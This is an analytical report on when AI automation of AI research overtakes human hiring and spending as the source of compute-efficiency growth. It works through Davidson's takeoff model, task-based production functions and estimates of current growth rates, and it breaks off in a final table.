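# When AI automation of research overtakes human investment as the driver of compute efficiency growth

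## Compute efficiency and the research that raises it

Compute efficiency is the amount of useful AI computation that a dollar of hardware buys. It rises as engineers design chips that do more arithmetic per dollar and researchers find algorithms that get more out of the same amount of arithmetic. Until recently, people did almost all of this research, and it grew as fast as companies hired researchers and raised their budgets. AI systems have now begun to do some of the work. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that these systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them. As AI does a larger share of the research, it contributes more to the growth of total research effort, and at some share its contribution overtakes that of new staff and bigger budgets.

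The answer matters because many forecasts extend the recent trend in efficiency, which depends on a pace of hiring that nobody can sustain for long. OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year since late 2022, according to figures collected in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). Five more years at that pace would multiply its staff by 64. When hiring slows, efficiency gains should slow too, unless AI has by then replaced people as the main source of growth in research.

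### Hardware, software and effective compute

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and FLOP per dollar is the usual measure of progress in hardware. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) tracks how many calculations per second one inflation-adjusted dollar buys when spent on a GPU, the parallel chip on which developers train most large AI models. Multiplying this by the number of seconds the chip will run gives FLOP per dollar, so the two measures grow at the same rate if chip lifespans stay about the same.

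Software efficiency is how much an AI system gets out of each FLOP compared with a base year. "Software" covers everything except the hardware, including the model's architecture, the training algorithm and the choice of data. Researchers measure efficiency by fixing a level of performance and seeing how much less computation a newer system needs to reach it. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) cites OpenAI's finding that the computation needed to run an image recognition system at a constant standard fell to one eighteenth between 2012 and 2017, which means that efficiency doubled about every 15 months.

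Tom Davidson (2023), in a report on the speed of AI progress for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, combines both measures with spending:

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Suppose a laboratory spends $100 million on a training run in the base year, when a dollar buys 10^18 FLOP. It gets 10^26 FLOP, and since software efficiency in the base year is 1 by definition, its effective compute is also 10^26. A few years later, chips deliver twice as many FLOP per dollar, and better algorithms make each FLOP worth three base-year FLOP. The same $100 million now buys 2 × 10^26 FLOP, equivalent to 6 × 10^26 base-year FLOP, so compute efficiency has risen sixfold. If the laboratory also doubles its budget, effective compute rises twelvefold, but compute efficiency still rises only sixfold because the extra doubling came from spending rather than research.

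Since the factors multiply, their growth rates add. We write g(X) for the continuous yearly growth rate of X, which is the natural logarithm of the factor by which X grows in a year. Doubling every year is a growth rate of 69%, tripling is 110%, and growing sixfold is 179%.

This accounting combines two kinds of improvement that Eth and Davidson distinguish. Some improvements let a system do the same thing with less computation, and others let it do something no earlier system could do. Davidson's framework treats the second kind as equivalent to a larger training run. Efficiency in training a model also differs from efficiency in running it. Running models more efficiently gives a laboratory more AI researchers from the same chips, while training them more efficiently gives it better ones. Chan and colleagues point out that existing estimates of the returns to AI research use training efficiency,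 although running efficiency is more directly related to the size of an automated workforce. Nobody knows how similar the returns are under the two measures.

### How research turns into efficiency

The models of AI research borrow an equation from the economics of innovation. With A for efficiency and R for research input, meaning the total research effort per year by people and AI together, it reads

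dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

The constant δ only sets the units. The exponent λ represents the parallelisation penalty. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers working at once multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.7, or about 1.6, because some of them duplicate each other's work and others have to wait for results that more people cannot speed up. The exponent β represents the exhaustion of easy ideas. When β is above zero, each further percentage gain in efficiency takes more research than the last.

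Integrating the equation shows that, once a field has some history, efficiency is proportional to cumulative research input raised to the power r. Here r equals 1/β, and cumulative research input is the running total of R^λ rather than R. The exponent r, the returns to research, is therefore the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. With r = 2, doubling cumulative research input makes software four times as efficient.

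Now let research input grow at a steady rate. R^λ then grows at λ times that rate, and after a while so does its running total. Efficiency grows r times as fast as the total, which gives the formula on which the crossover calculation depends:

g(efficiency) = r × λ × g(research input)

With r = 2, λ = 0.7 and research input that doubles every year, efficiency grows at a continuous rate of 2 × 0.7 × 69%, or 97% a year, which multiplies it by 2.6 each year. If research input stays flat instead, the running total grows only linearly. After twenty years of constant effort, a field needs another twenty to double the total and forty more to double it again. The total's growth rate falls towards zero, so efficiency can keep growing exponentially only if research input does too.

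Moore's law is the standard example. For decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a growth rate of 35% a year. Nicholas Bloom and co-authors argued in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that the industry kept up this pace only by putting more and more researchers on the problem. Chan and colleagues cite the same work for agriculture and drug development, where constant progress also took a growing research force. If r × λ for chips were 5, to take an illustrative value, research input would have to grow by 7% a year, doubling every decade, to keep Moore's law going. If the industry had instead held its research effort constant, progress would have slowed from then on, even without a physical limit.

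Papers define r differently, so their published values are not always directly comparable. Chan and colleagues define it as λ/β, which already includes the parallelisation penalty and corresponds to r × λ in the formula above. They quote estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) for three subfields of AI, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9 and 90% intervals that reach as low as 0.4 and as high as 3.2.

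The product r × λ is also much better known than either r or λ. The average λ across Ho and Whitfill's three subfields is 1.40. Taken literally, this would mean that each researcher gets more done when more of them work at once, which is hard to believe. More likely, the historical data cannot distinguish a high λ with a high β from a low λ with a low β, because effort and efficiency rose together.

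### The automated fraction

The automated fraction, f, is the share of research tasks that AI does, with each task weighted by its economic value before automation. For example, a laboratory might spend 40% of its research payroll on writing and debugging code, 35% on designing and interpreting experiments, and 25% on deciding what to work on. If AI does all of the coding and nothing else, f is 0.4.

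The weights must be based on spending from before automation. Once AI does a task cheaply, the task's share of total spending tends to shrink, as Davidson notes for the economy as a whole. Weights based on current spending could therefore make automation appear to fall while it was actually rising.

Davidson also separates AI that can "readily perform" a task from AI that can "readily automate" it. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their workflows to the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. Automating the task also requires enough computing power to run enough copies of the AI to replace everyone who does the task now. If AI could write all the code in the example above, but the laboratory's chips could run only half the copies needed, AI could perform 40% of the research and automate 20% of it. The share it has actually taken over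 may be lower still, because a firm may not have started adapting its workflows. Only work that AI actually does adds to research input, so f has to measure that share.

Nobody observes f directly. Tadepalli points out that there is no comprehensive list of AI research tasks and no record of which ones AI does. Anthropic has come closest by sorting its own model development into 378 categories and weighting them by staff time, but it published only aggregate shares. Staff time is also an imperfect measure of value, since an hour spent choosing the right research direction can be worth far more than an hour of debugging. And the list of tasks changes, because AI creates new tasks as it takes over old ones.

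The choice of weights can greatly change the answer. Tadepalli analyses 96 software and research tasks that the evaluation organisation METR timed skilled people doing. Three quarters of them take a person less than 1.3 hours, but tasks longer than four hours account for 74% of the total hours. An AI that could do every task up to 1.3 hours and nothing longer would have automated three quarters of the set by number of tasks, but less than 26% of it by working time.

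### Current growth rates

Software efficiency is the fastest-growing part of compute efficiency on most estimates, but its growth rate is also the most uncertain. The broadest recent estimate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the research organisation Epoch AI. Their paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. They estimated how much capability extra computation adds on its own by comparing models within three of Meta's LLaMA families, where size varied but the training recipe did not. They attributed any further rise in capability among frontier models to better algorithms.

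Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of six each year, with a range from no improvement to 50-fold. The range is wide mostly because of the LLaMA step. The first two model families imply yearly gains of about five and four times, while LLaMA 3.1 implies about 20 times, a figure they distrust. Chan and colleagues use a doubling time of 4.5 months for software progress, but they take it from Ho and colleagues' paper, so it is not an independent measurement.

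Other estimates are mostly lower. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier Epoch study, found that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three commonly quoted halving times of 8, 7½ and 6 months, though the last is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, not a measurement. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports that published estimates range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Tadepalli combines four estimates and gives half the weight to the falling price of running open models at a fixed level of performance, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

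For hardware, Epoch AI estimates the performance per dollar of AI chips bought in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. It counts bit-operations rather than FLOP, so the figure is a proxy. Epoch AI (2026) and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* both find that the computation used in the most demanding training runs has grown about fivefold a year, but a laboratory's total computing power may grow at a different rate. The staff figures are headcounts that include people who do no research.

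| Quantity | Factor per year | g | Range or caveat | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software efficiency (training) | 6 | 179% | 1 to 50 | Ho and colleagues |
| Software efficiency (training, 2012–2023) | 2.7 | 99% | 1.8 to 6.3 (95% interval) | *Algorithmic progress in language models* |
| Software efficiency (pooled, mainly running costs) | 2.5 | 92% | 1.5 to 7.5 | Tadepalli |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 | 40% | 1.36 to 1.66 (90% interval) | Epoch AI |
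| Computation in frontier training runs | 5 | 161% | single runs, not a laboratory's total | Epoch AI |
| Spending on computing power | 3.7 | 131% | point estimate from Ho and Whitfill | Tadepalli |
| Staff at leading AI laboratories | 2.3 to 2.4 | 85% to 88% | all staff, not only researchers | Tadepalli |
| Research and engineering staff, whole sector | 1.23 | 21% | point estimate | Tadepalli |

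*From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year and calls that conservative. The figures in the table support this, since multiplying fivefold growth in computation by Tadepalli's pooled figure for software gives 12.5, and multiplying it by the central estimate of Ho and colleagues gives 30.

The growth rates in the two staff rows differ by a factor of four, so the research law's result depends heavily on which one is used. Tadepalli uses the laboratories' rate, about 86%. Dividing software growth of 92% by that rate gives r × λ of about 1.07. Using the sector's 21% instead would give a value above 4. The laboratories' rate is the natural choice if a few companies produce most of the ideas that advance the frontier. But if those companies draw heavily on work published elsewhere, research input has grown more slowly than their staff, and each unit of it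 has produced more progress than this rate implies.

### How much measured progress depends on scale

Ho and colleagues assume that a better algorithm reduces the compute needed for a training run by the same factor, whatever the size of the run. They say they lacked the data to test this in detail. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption on small models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found that it did not hold for the most important innovations.

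They first removed modern improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more computation it needed. Most of the improvements raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an older design, less than the 21.7 times that multiplying their separate gains would predict.

Then they trained models of different sizes in two architectures, the transformer, which current language models use, and the LSTM, a common earlier design. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about 8 times less computation than the LSTM to reach an easy performance target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating the curves to 2023 training budgets implies an advantage of about 350 times for an early transformer. A better rule for dividing computation between model size and training data adds a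 further factor of 3.7 at that scale.

Gundlach and colleagues can reconstruct a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and these two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it in logarithmic terms. The improvements that work equally well at every scale together raised efficiency by a factor of 2.6 over the eleven years, or about 9% a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had credited the transformer with a sevenfold gain, about 20% of the total, whereas Gundlach and colleagues put its share at 72%.

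The measured rate of progress therefore depends on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers with a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each input. Compared with LSTMs, the efficiency of the series grows by 63% a year. Compared with ordinary transformers, it doesn't grow at all, because the series is always twice as efficient. Nothing new is discovered after the first model, and the growth relative to LSTMs comes entirely from bigger compute budgets, which widen the gap.

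This is a problem for the research law, which attributes all growth in software efficiency to research. If part of that growth came from larger training runs, dividing all of it by staff growth overestimates the returns to research. Chan and colleagues warn of the same bias. The error could be large. With the laboratories' staff growth of 86%, the sixfold yearly gain of Ho and colleagues implies r × λ of about 2.1, while the scale-independent 9% implies about 0.1.

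The lower number surely understates the contribution of research. Larger budgets could bring out the transformer's strengths only because somebody had invented it, so research also deserves part of the credit for the scale-dependent gains. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so reaching the budgets of 2023 takes a long extrapolation that depends heavily on how well the LSTM scales. The reconstruction also stops in 2023, before reasoning models, and its total gain is a factor of 6.5 below the 22,000-fold gain that earlier work estimated for the same years. Still, a laboratory that keeps enlarging its training runs can expect software gains closer to the measured rates than one with fixed computing power can, and nobody has yet measured how large the difference would be.

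## The basic calculation for software research

The *Takeoff speeds report*, the full version of Tom Davidson's 2023 study for Open Philanthropy, calculates that AI automation overtakes human investment as the driver of software progress once AI does about 25% of research tasks. The algebra takes one line, and most of the difficulty is in choosing the growth rates and deciding what counts as a human contribution.

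### Davidson's argument

Davidson begins with the two extremes. If people do all the research, research input is the number of researchers, L. If AI does all of it, research input is the effective compute used to run AI researchers, C, because twice as much effective compute can run twice as many copies of them.

For the cases in between, he divides research into many tasks and multiplies the inputs to all of them together. Every task is therefore necessary: if nobody works on one of them, research input is zero. People spread themselves evenly over the tasks that AI doesn't do, and AI systems do the rest. If AI does a fraction f of the tasks, research input is, up to a constant,

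I = L^(1−f) × C^f

Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) uses one to combine scientists with computing power, and its model also implies that computing power will outgrow the number of scientists. This form gives a high estimate of AI's contribution, because doubling the input to a tenth of the tasks always raises research input by 7%, even if AI already does those tasks a thousand times over and everyone is waiting for people to finish the others. Later in his report, Davidson uses a form that gives a lower estimate.

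Taking growth rates turns the exponents into weights:

g(I) = (1−f) × g(L) + f × g(C)

Davidson finds that once AI can do a software research task, there is nearly always enough computing power to replace the people who do it now, because few people work in software research.

He then needs the two growth rates. For human inputs he uses 25% a year, his forecast for the period after investors and governments "wake up" to what AI is worth, compared with about 20% before. The evidence for this is thin and comes mainly from a count of authors in three branches of machine learning, where research inputs grew by 20% a year in computer vision, 36% in language processing and 42% in work on graphs. Davidson suspects the true rates were lower, and says he would be surprised by a future rate below 15% or above 40%. The 25% is growth in spending after inflation. He assumes salaries rise by 2% a year,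 so the number of researchers, L, grows by only 23%.

He assumes that effective compute grows by 100% a year, which he calls a ballpark figure. That figure is for the largest training run, whereas C is the computing power that runs AI researchers, and the two may grow at different rates. His other forecasts suggest that the figure is reasonable for C as well. He expects world spending on AI computation to grow by 22% a year and software efficiency by 31%. FLOP per dollar had recently grown by about 25% a year, and he expects that rate to reach up to 88% eventually. Adding these rates gives annual growth of between 78% and 141% in the world's total effective compute (own arithmetic).

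With these rates, AI adds f × 100% to the yearly growth of research input. This contribution exceeds 25% once f exceeds 25%, which is Davidson's result.

In a footnote he says about 35% would be more realistic, mostly because the tasks left to people become bottlenecks, so extra AI work adds less than the formula implies. The same footnote mentions a second simplification, which makes 25% too high rather than too low.

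### Two definitions of the crossover

The second simplification is that Davidson compares AI's contribution with the full 25% by which human inputs grow, although his equation gives human growth a weight of 1−f. When AI does a quarter of the tasks, growth in human inputs adds only 0.75 × 25%, or about 19%, which is already less than the 25% that AI adds.

The two terms are equal when f × g(C) = (1−f) × g(L). Solving for f gives the crossover fraction:

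f* = g(L) / (g(L) + g(C))

With Davidson's rates this is 25/125, or 20%. His footnote refers to his uncorrected answer as 0.2, though the main text has 0.25. The 0.2 may be left over from an earlier draft.

Growth in the number of researchers matters less as AI takes over tasks, because new researchers can only work on the tasks that are left. If AI does two of a laboratory's ten equally important tasks, a year of continuous staff growth at 25% multiplies the human input to the other eight by 1.28. A year of continuous growth at 100% multiplies AI's input to its two tasks by 2.72. Weighted by their shares of the tasks, these become 1.28^0.8 and 2.72^0.2, which are both about 1.22, so people and AI contribute equally to growth and together multiply research input by 1.49.

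Davidson's 25% is the point at which AI adds as much as hiring would have added in a world without AI. The 20% is the point at which AI starts to add more than hiring does, given that AI has already taken over some of the work. We need the second definition to decide what drives efficiency growth, so f* has that meaning from here on. It also still works when staff grow faster than effective compute. If staff grew by 120% a year and effective compute by 100%, Davidson's comparison would put the crossover at 120% of all tasks, which is impossible, while f* would be 55%.

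### How growth rates change the result

The crossover fraction, f*, depends only on the ratio of the two growth rates. If effective compute grows four times as fast as staff, f* is 20%, whether compute grows at 100% and staff at 25%, or compute at 200% and staff at 50%.

Both rates have turned out higher than Davidson expected in 2023, at least inside the leading laboratories. The laboratories' staff grow by about 86% a year, more than twice the rate he said would surprise him. For effective compute, Tadepalli's rates for spending (131%) and software (92%) and Epoch AI's rate for chips (40%) add up to 263%. Replacing Tadepalli's software rate with the 179% from Ho and colleagues raises the total to 350%.

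*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is a growth rate of about 94% a year, continuously compounded, which supports the lower estimate.

The thresholds in the following table are own arithmetic, except for Davidson's 25%.

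| Growth rates used | g(L) | g(C) | f* | Davidson's comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Davidson's forecast | 25% | 100% | 20% | 25% |
| Slow growth in compute | 25% | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| Fast growth in compute | 25% | 250% | 9% | 10% |
| Fast growth in both | 70% | 250% | 22% | 28% |
| Current: laboratory staff, slower software | 86% | 263% | 25% | 33% |
| Current: laboratory staff, faster software | 86% | 350% | 20% | 25% |
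| Current: whole sector's staff, slower software | 21% | 263% | 7% | 8% |
| Current: whole sector's staff, faster software | 21% | 350% | 6% | 6% |

Davidson's 20% threshold is still surprisingly accurate if L means the staff of the leading laboratories, because he underestimated both rates by roughly a factor of three and the errors nearly cancel. If L means everyone in the sector who does research or engineering, the threshold is about a third as high. The threshold depends much more on who counts as a researcher than on which of the two estimates of software progress is used.

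Better data would help with both choices. Cunningham and colleagues say that among the biggest unknowns in the field are how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside laboratories and how laboratories divide their research budgets between people, data and computing power.

The budget split matters because C can grow faster than a laboratory's total effective compute while AI researchers receive a growing share of that compute. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart of the daily dollar value of AI use by the company's median researcher. This was close to zero in February 2026, about $50 in April, $150 in June and $600 in late August. The twelvefold rise from April took under five months, which is much faster than growth of 263% a year, a rate that takes a full year to multiply effective compute by 14.

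These dollars measure C only indirectly. Willison guesses that the jump after July came when employees got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra, so some of it may reflect a more expensive model. Some of it probably reflects tasks that AI did not do before, which is growth in f. A share also can't keep growing forever. In Davidson's model, the share of the world's computing power that goes to AI software researchers rises very quickly to about 10% and then stops. While the share is rising, though, it lowers the threshold f*. If it doubled every year, that would add 69 percentage points to g(C), and with laboratory staff growing at 86% and slower software progress, f* would fall from 25% to 21%.

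The threshold can also fall because people contribute less. Suppose AI does 10% of the research in a laboratory whose staff grows by 86% a year and whose effective compute grows by 263%. People add 77 percentage points to the annual growth of research input, and AI adds 26. If staff growth slows to 25% a year and nothing else changes, people add only 23 points, so AI has overtaken them without taking over any new tasks. But research input now grows by 49% a year instead of 104%, so a crossover reached this way is a sign of slower progress.

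### The returns to research

The formula for f* does not include the returns to research, r, or the parallelisation penalty, λ. Software efficiency grows r × λ times as fast as research input, so r × λ multiplies the human and AI terms equally and cancels out. If ideas become twice as hard to find, the contributions of an extra researcher and an extra AI fall by the same proportion.

They do affect f* indirectly, because software efficiency is part of effective compute. When AI speeds up research, software improves faster, so the same chips run more AI researchers and g(C) rises. Davidson's 100% leaves this out, because the 31% of it that comes from software is the growth that human investment alone would produce.

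His figures allow a correction, which is this report's own calculation. Suppose the other 69 percentage points of g(C) come from chips and spending and stay fixed. At the crossover, research input then grows by 41% a year, and software grows by 52% if r is 1.25, Davidson's central estimate for software. This raises g(C) to 121% and lowers f* from 20% to 17%.

Davidson got the estimate of 1.25 by halving the figure of about 2.5 implied by progress in image recognition. He halved it because researchers can test ideas quickly on image recognition and might learn more slowly about systems that nobody has built yet. With 2.5, f* would be 12%. Across the range he uses in his simulations, f* falls from 20% at 0.8 to 8% at 5.

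All of these figures assume that software progress has had time to catch up with faster research. This takes years, because efficiency depends on all the research done so far, not just this year's. Davidson shows in an appendix that it takes longer when the parallelisation penalty is stronger. In the short run, f* therefore stays closer to 20%.

The penalty cancels only if it applies equally to people and AI, which it may not. A laboratory can use better chips and software to run more AI researchers at once, or to run the same number faster. Faster researchers don't get in each other's way any more than slow ones do. Davidson puts λ at roughly two thirds, which implies that one researcher working a thousand times as fast achieves ten times as much as a thousand researchers working side by side. He treats speed as a one-off advantage of AI. If instead all the growth in C went into speed, the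 penalty would not apply to the AI term, and f* would fall from 20% to 14%. That is an extreme case, because fast AI systems would often have to wait for slow people or slow experiments.

### A rising automated fraction

The calculation so far has held f constant while staff and effective compute grew. In reality f is rising, and each new task that AI takes over increases research input separately from that growth.

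The size of the push follows from the task model. If L people share a fraction 1−f of the tasks, the human input per task is L/(1−f). AI's input per task is C/f, measured in the number of people it would take to do the same work. Let k be the second divided by the first. With k = 10, a task that AI does gets ten times as much work as a task that people do. Writing f' for the yearly increase in f, the growth equation becomes

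g(I) = (1−f) × g(L) + f × g(C) + f' × ln(k)

If f rises by 10 percentage points a year and k is 10, the last term is 0.1 × 2.3, or 23% a year. That is almost as much as human growth would contribute without any automation under Davidson's forecast. If k is 1, the last term is zero, because AI does the same amount of work on the task as people did before.

Under Cobb-Douglas production, a laboratory gets the most research for its money by spending the same amount on every task of equal weight. If it does so, k is the cost of having people do a task divided by the cost of having AI do the same work.

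In Davidson's model, better software increases AI's contribution to research in two ways. It makes training runs more effective, so AI can do more tasks, and it lets the same chips run more copies of the AI. His simulations include both effects, but his 25% figure counts only the extra copies.

Davidson's estimates also suggest how fast f might rise. He thinks that training AI that can do all tasks would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that can do 20% of them. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, human investment alone achieves this increase in about eight years, so f rises by an average of 10 percentage points a year. Going from 1% to 20% takes half as long in his model, so f rises by only about 5 points a year over that range.

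At 5 points a year and k = 10, the extra term is 11%. With Davidson's growth rates, counting it as part of AI's contribution lowers f* from 20% to 11% (own arithmetic). At 10 points a year, f* would be 2%, so AI would overtake human investment almost as soon as it began to do any research. With laboratory staff growing by 86% a year and effective compute by 263%, 10 points a year would lower f* from 25% to 18%.

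Chan and colleagues expect AI to do most AI research within a few years. If f went from 15% to 55% in four years, it would rise by an average of 10 percentage points a year. How the rise would be spread over those years is less clear. Davidson assumes that each tenfold increase in training unlocks more tasks than the last, so the push gets stronger with time. Tadepalli assumes that each 1% improvement in technology removes a fixed percentage of the tasks that only people can do. If technology improves at a steady rate, f rises fastest at first, when most tasks still require people, and the push is strongest before the crossover.

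The value of k is just as uncertain. If training holds automation back, as Davidson expects, there may be plenty of computing power available by the time AI can do a task, which would put k well above 1 from the start. But he also expects harder tasks to need more computing power. In his central case, matching a person at the hardest tasks takes 100 times as much as at the easiest 20%. AI could then be hardly cheaper than people at its newest tasks, which determine the size of the push, even if it is very cheap at its old ones.

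Cunningham and Parker Whitfill (METR, 2026) say that the most uncertain relationship in their model is the one between AI capabilities and the pace of algorithmic progress. Both f' and k are part of that relationship. It seems safe to say that a rising f lowers the threshold, though the reduction could be anything from a point or two to nearly all of it.

### Who gets the credit for computing power

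The formula counts all growth in C as AI's contribution. But C grows partly because companies buy more chips, and buying chips is as much a human investment as hiring. OpenAI's researchers, for example, use $600 of AI a day because the company pays for it.

In Davidson's forecast, 22 of the 100 percentage points of growth in effective compute come from rising world spending. If those 22 points count as human investment, the condition for the crossover becomes

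f × 78% = (1−f) × 25% + f × 22%

and f* rises from 20% to 31%. More generally, if m is the part of g(C) that counts as human, then

f* = g(L) / (g(L) + g(C) − 2m)

The factor of two arises because moving one point from one side of the comparison to the other changes the difference by two points. When m is more than half of g(C), people stay ahead even if AI does all the research. This calculation is this report's own, not Davidson's.

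Today's growth rates are very close to that limit. Spending on computing power grows by 131% a year and effective compute by 263%, so spending accounts for half of the growth. If laboratory staff grows by 86%, f* would be 99% instead of 25%. The difference is smaller with the faster software progress estimated by Ho and colleagues, where f* would be 49% instead of 20%. No other premise changes the result this much.

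Some of the spending might count as AI's contribution, because companies pay for chips partly with what they earn from selling AI, and investors lend them money because they expect those earnings to grow. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) includes this loop in a later model, where automation raises economic output and higher output finances more research. Nobody has measured how much of the growth in spending comes from AI earnings, but if it were half, m would be about 66 points, and f* would be 40% at current rates with the slower estimate of software progress.

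One could also attribute part of the remaining growth in C to people, since they still do much of the research that makes chips and software better. Taken to its conclusion, this reasoning leads to the different question of whether efficiency would keep accelerating if human investment stopped growing.

How to count spending depends on what might limit research. If laboratories run out of people to hire, spending on chips can still grow, and the relevant threshold is 25% at current rates. If investors pull out, they would stop funding chips as well as salaries, and the threshold is far higher.

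If a laboratory has f at 25%, staff growing by 86% a year and effective compute growing by 263%, its research input grows by 130% a year. Half of that growth comes from staff and half from AI, so by this measure AI has just become the main driver. If only hiring stops, research input still grows by 66% a year. If the chip budget stops growing too, effective compute at first grows by 132% a year, from better chips and software alone, and research input grows by 33%, a quarter of its original rate. Even that rate would fall, because slower research would slow improvements in software.

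### Spending on computing power

Davidson applies the same reasoning to spending on computing power and finds that AI overtakes human investment there at about 45% automation. Here f is the automated share of all cognitive work in the economy, rather than of research tasks.

He starts from world output, Y, which depends on physical capital K (machines, buildings and so on) as well as on work by people and AI:

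Y = K^0.5 × L^(0.5(1−f)) × C^(0.5f)

AI's contribution to economic growth is therefore 0.5 × f × g(C), or f × 50% with his 100% growth in effective compute. He assumes that each percentage point AI adds to the growth of the world economy also adds one percentage point to the growth of spending on computing power. Without AI's help, he expects that spending to grow by 22% a year. This figure is a guess at how fast manufacturers could expand chip production if demand were almost unlimited, based on the revenue of the chipmaker TSMC, the time it takes to build a factory, and the growth of munitions production in the Second World War. AI's contribution, f × 50%, exceeds 22% once f passes 44%.

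Here it makes sense to compare AI's contribution with all human-driven growth. Davidson adds this contribution to the 22%, so automation does not reduce the human part as it does in research.

The threshold for spending comes later than the one for software research because of physical capital. Half of world output depends on capital, which AI's cognitive work can't replace, so AI's growth counts for half as much. Davidson gives capital no role in software research. Without capital, the spending threshold would be 22%, slightly below his 25% for software, because human spending grows a little more slowly than human research inputs.

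The gap in time could be larger than the gap between 25% and 45% suggests. Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy treats software and hardware research as somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy. By the time AI can do 20% of economic tasks, it may already do 40% of research tasks. AI could then lead in research for years before it led in spending. During those years, most of the growth in spending would still come from human investment, which supports counting that growth on the human side when AI reaches the crossover in research.

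Two of Davidson's assumptions affect the 45% threshold in opposite directions. He assumes AI's effect is spread evenly across the economy, and calls this conservative because companies short of chips would probably direct AI towards making more of them, which would bring the threshold forward. His 22% applies only once spending can grow no faster than chip factories do. Until then, a developer can take a larger share of existing production, and he expects spending on the largest training run to grow by about 97% a year, which AI's contribution of f × 50% cannot match at any f.

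Current growth is closer to this second case. If the laboratories' spending on computing power grows by 131% a year and effective compute by 263%, the threshold under the same formula is almost 100% (own arithmetic). The comparison is loose, since a few laboratories can expand much faster than the world's chip factories. But it suggests that AI won't become the main source of growth in spending until the current rush to buy chips slows down.

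## How tasks that AI cannot do raise the threshold

The basic formula overstates AI's contribution when a laboratory has a lot of AI. It multiplies the inputs to all tasks together, which implies that enough AI can make up for any shortage of human work, even if the AI only writes code and people still have to decide what to build.

Davidson's full model therefore uses a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function, in which extra work on one task only poorly makes up for a shortage of work on another. The crossover fraction f* then depends on how much AI labour a laboratory has, as well as on growth rates. With Davidson's growth rates, f* is 20% when AI labour is scarce and can exceed 70% when it is abundant.

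### How well one task makes up for another

Suppose a restaurant's cooks can make 100 meals an evening and its waiters can serve 100. If the owner buys equipment that lets the cooks make 400, the restaurant won't serve 400, because the waiters can't keep up. But it may serve more than 100, because dishes for the same table now come out together and the waiters make fewer trips.

The CES function captures how much the surplus helps in a single number, ρ (rho). For two equally important tasks with capacities a and b,

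output = (½ × a^ρ + ½ × b^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If ρ is 1, this is a simple average, and the restaurant serves 250 meals. As ρ approaches 0, the function approaches the multiplication used in the basic formula, which gives 200 meals. With ρ = −0.5, Davidson's best guess, the restaurant serves 178, and with ρ = −1 it serves 160. The more negative ρ is, the closer the number gets to the 100 meals the waiters could handle before.

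The values differ more if the kitchen has no limit. The number of meals is infinite at ρ = 0, but 400 at ρ = −0.5 and 200 at ρ = −1. Many economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), instead of ρ. A ρ of −0.5 corresponds to a σ of 0.67, and a ρ of −1 to a σ of 0.5.

### AI's share of growth

With the same inputs per task as in the basic model, L/(1−f) for people and C/f for AI, research input is

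I = [f × (C/f)^ρ + (1−f) × (L/(1−f))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Let s be the percentage by which I rises when C rises by 1%. Differentiating the logarithm of I gives the AI term in the brackets divided by the sum of both terms. Dividing top and bottom by (L/(1−f))^ρ leaves

s = f × k^ρ / (f × k^ρ + 1 − f)

where k is again AI input per automated task divided by human input per remaining task. A 1% increase in L raises I by the other 1−s percent. While f stays constant, research input therefore grows at s × g(C) + (1−s) × g(L), and the two contributions are equal when

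f* = g(L) / (g(L) + k^ρ × g(C))

This formula differs from the basic one only in the factor k^ρ, which discounts AI's growth. If ρ is −0.5, staff grows by 25% a year and effective compute grows by 100%, then f* is 20% at k = 1, where there is no discount. At k = 4 the factor halves AI's growth, so f* is 25/75, or 33%. At k = 100 it cuts AI's growth to a tenth, so f* is 25/35, or 71%. Davidson's remark that 35% would be more realistic than his headline figure fits a k of about 5. At the leading laboratories' current growth rates, 86% for staff and 263% for effective compute, f* is 25% at k = 1, 40% at k = 4 and 77% at k = 100.

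Values of k below 1 don't lower the threshold further. Tadepalli shows that if an automated task gets less work than a human one, the laboratory does better to move some people back to it until both get the same amount. A laboratory with 1,000 researchers and enough computing power to run AI equivalent to 250 more can usefully automate only 20% of its tasks, even if its AI can do 60% of them.

The formula for s implies that extra AI labour always raises research input but lowers AI's contribution to further growth. The table, calculated for this report, shows this for a laboratory where AI does 30% of the tasks, again with Davidson's growth rates and ρ = −0.5.

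| k | Research input compared with no AI | AI adds to yearly growth | People add to yearly growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.4 times | 30 points | 18 points |
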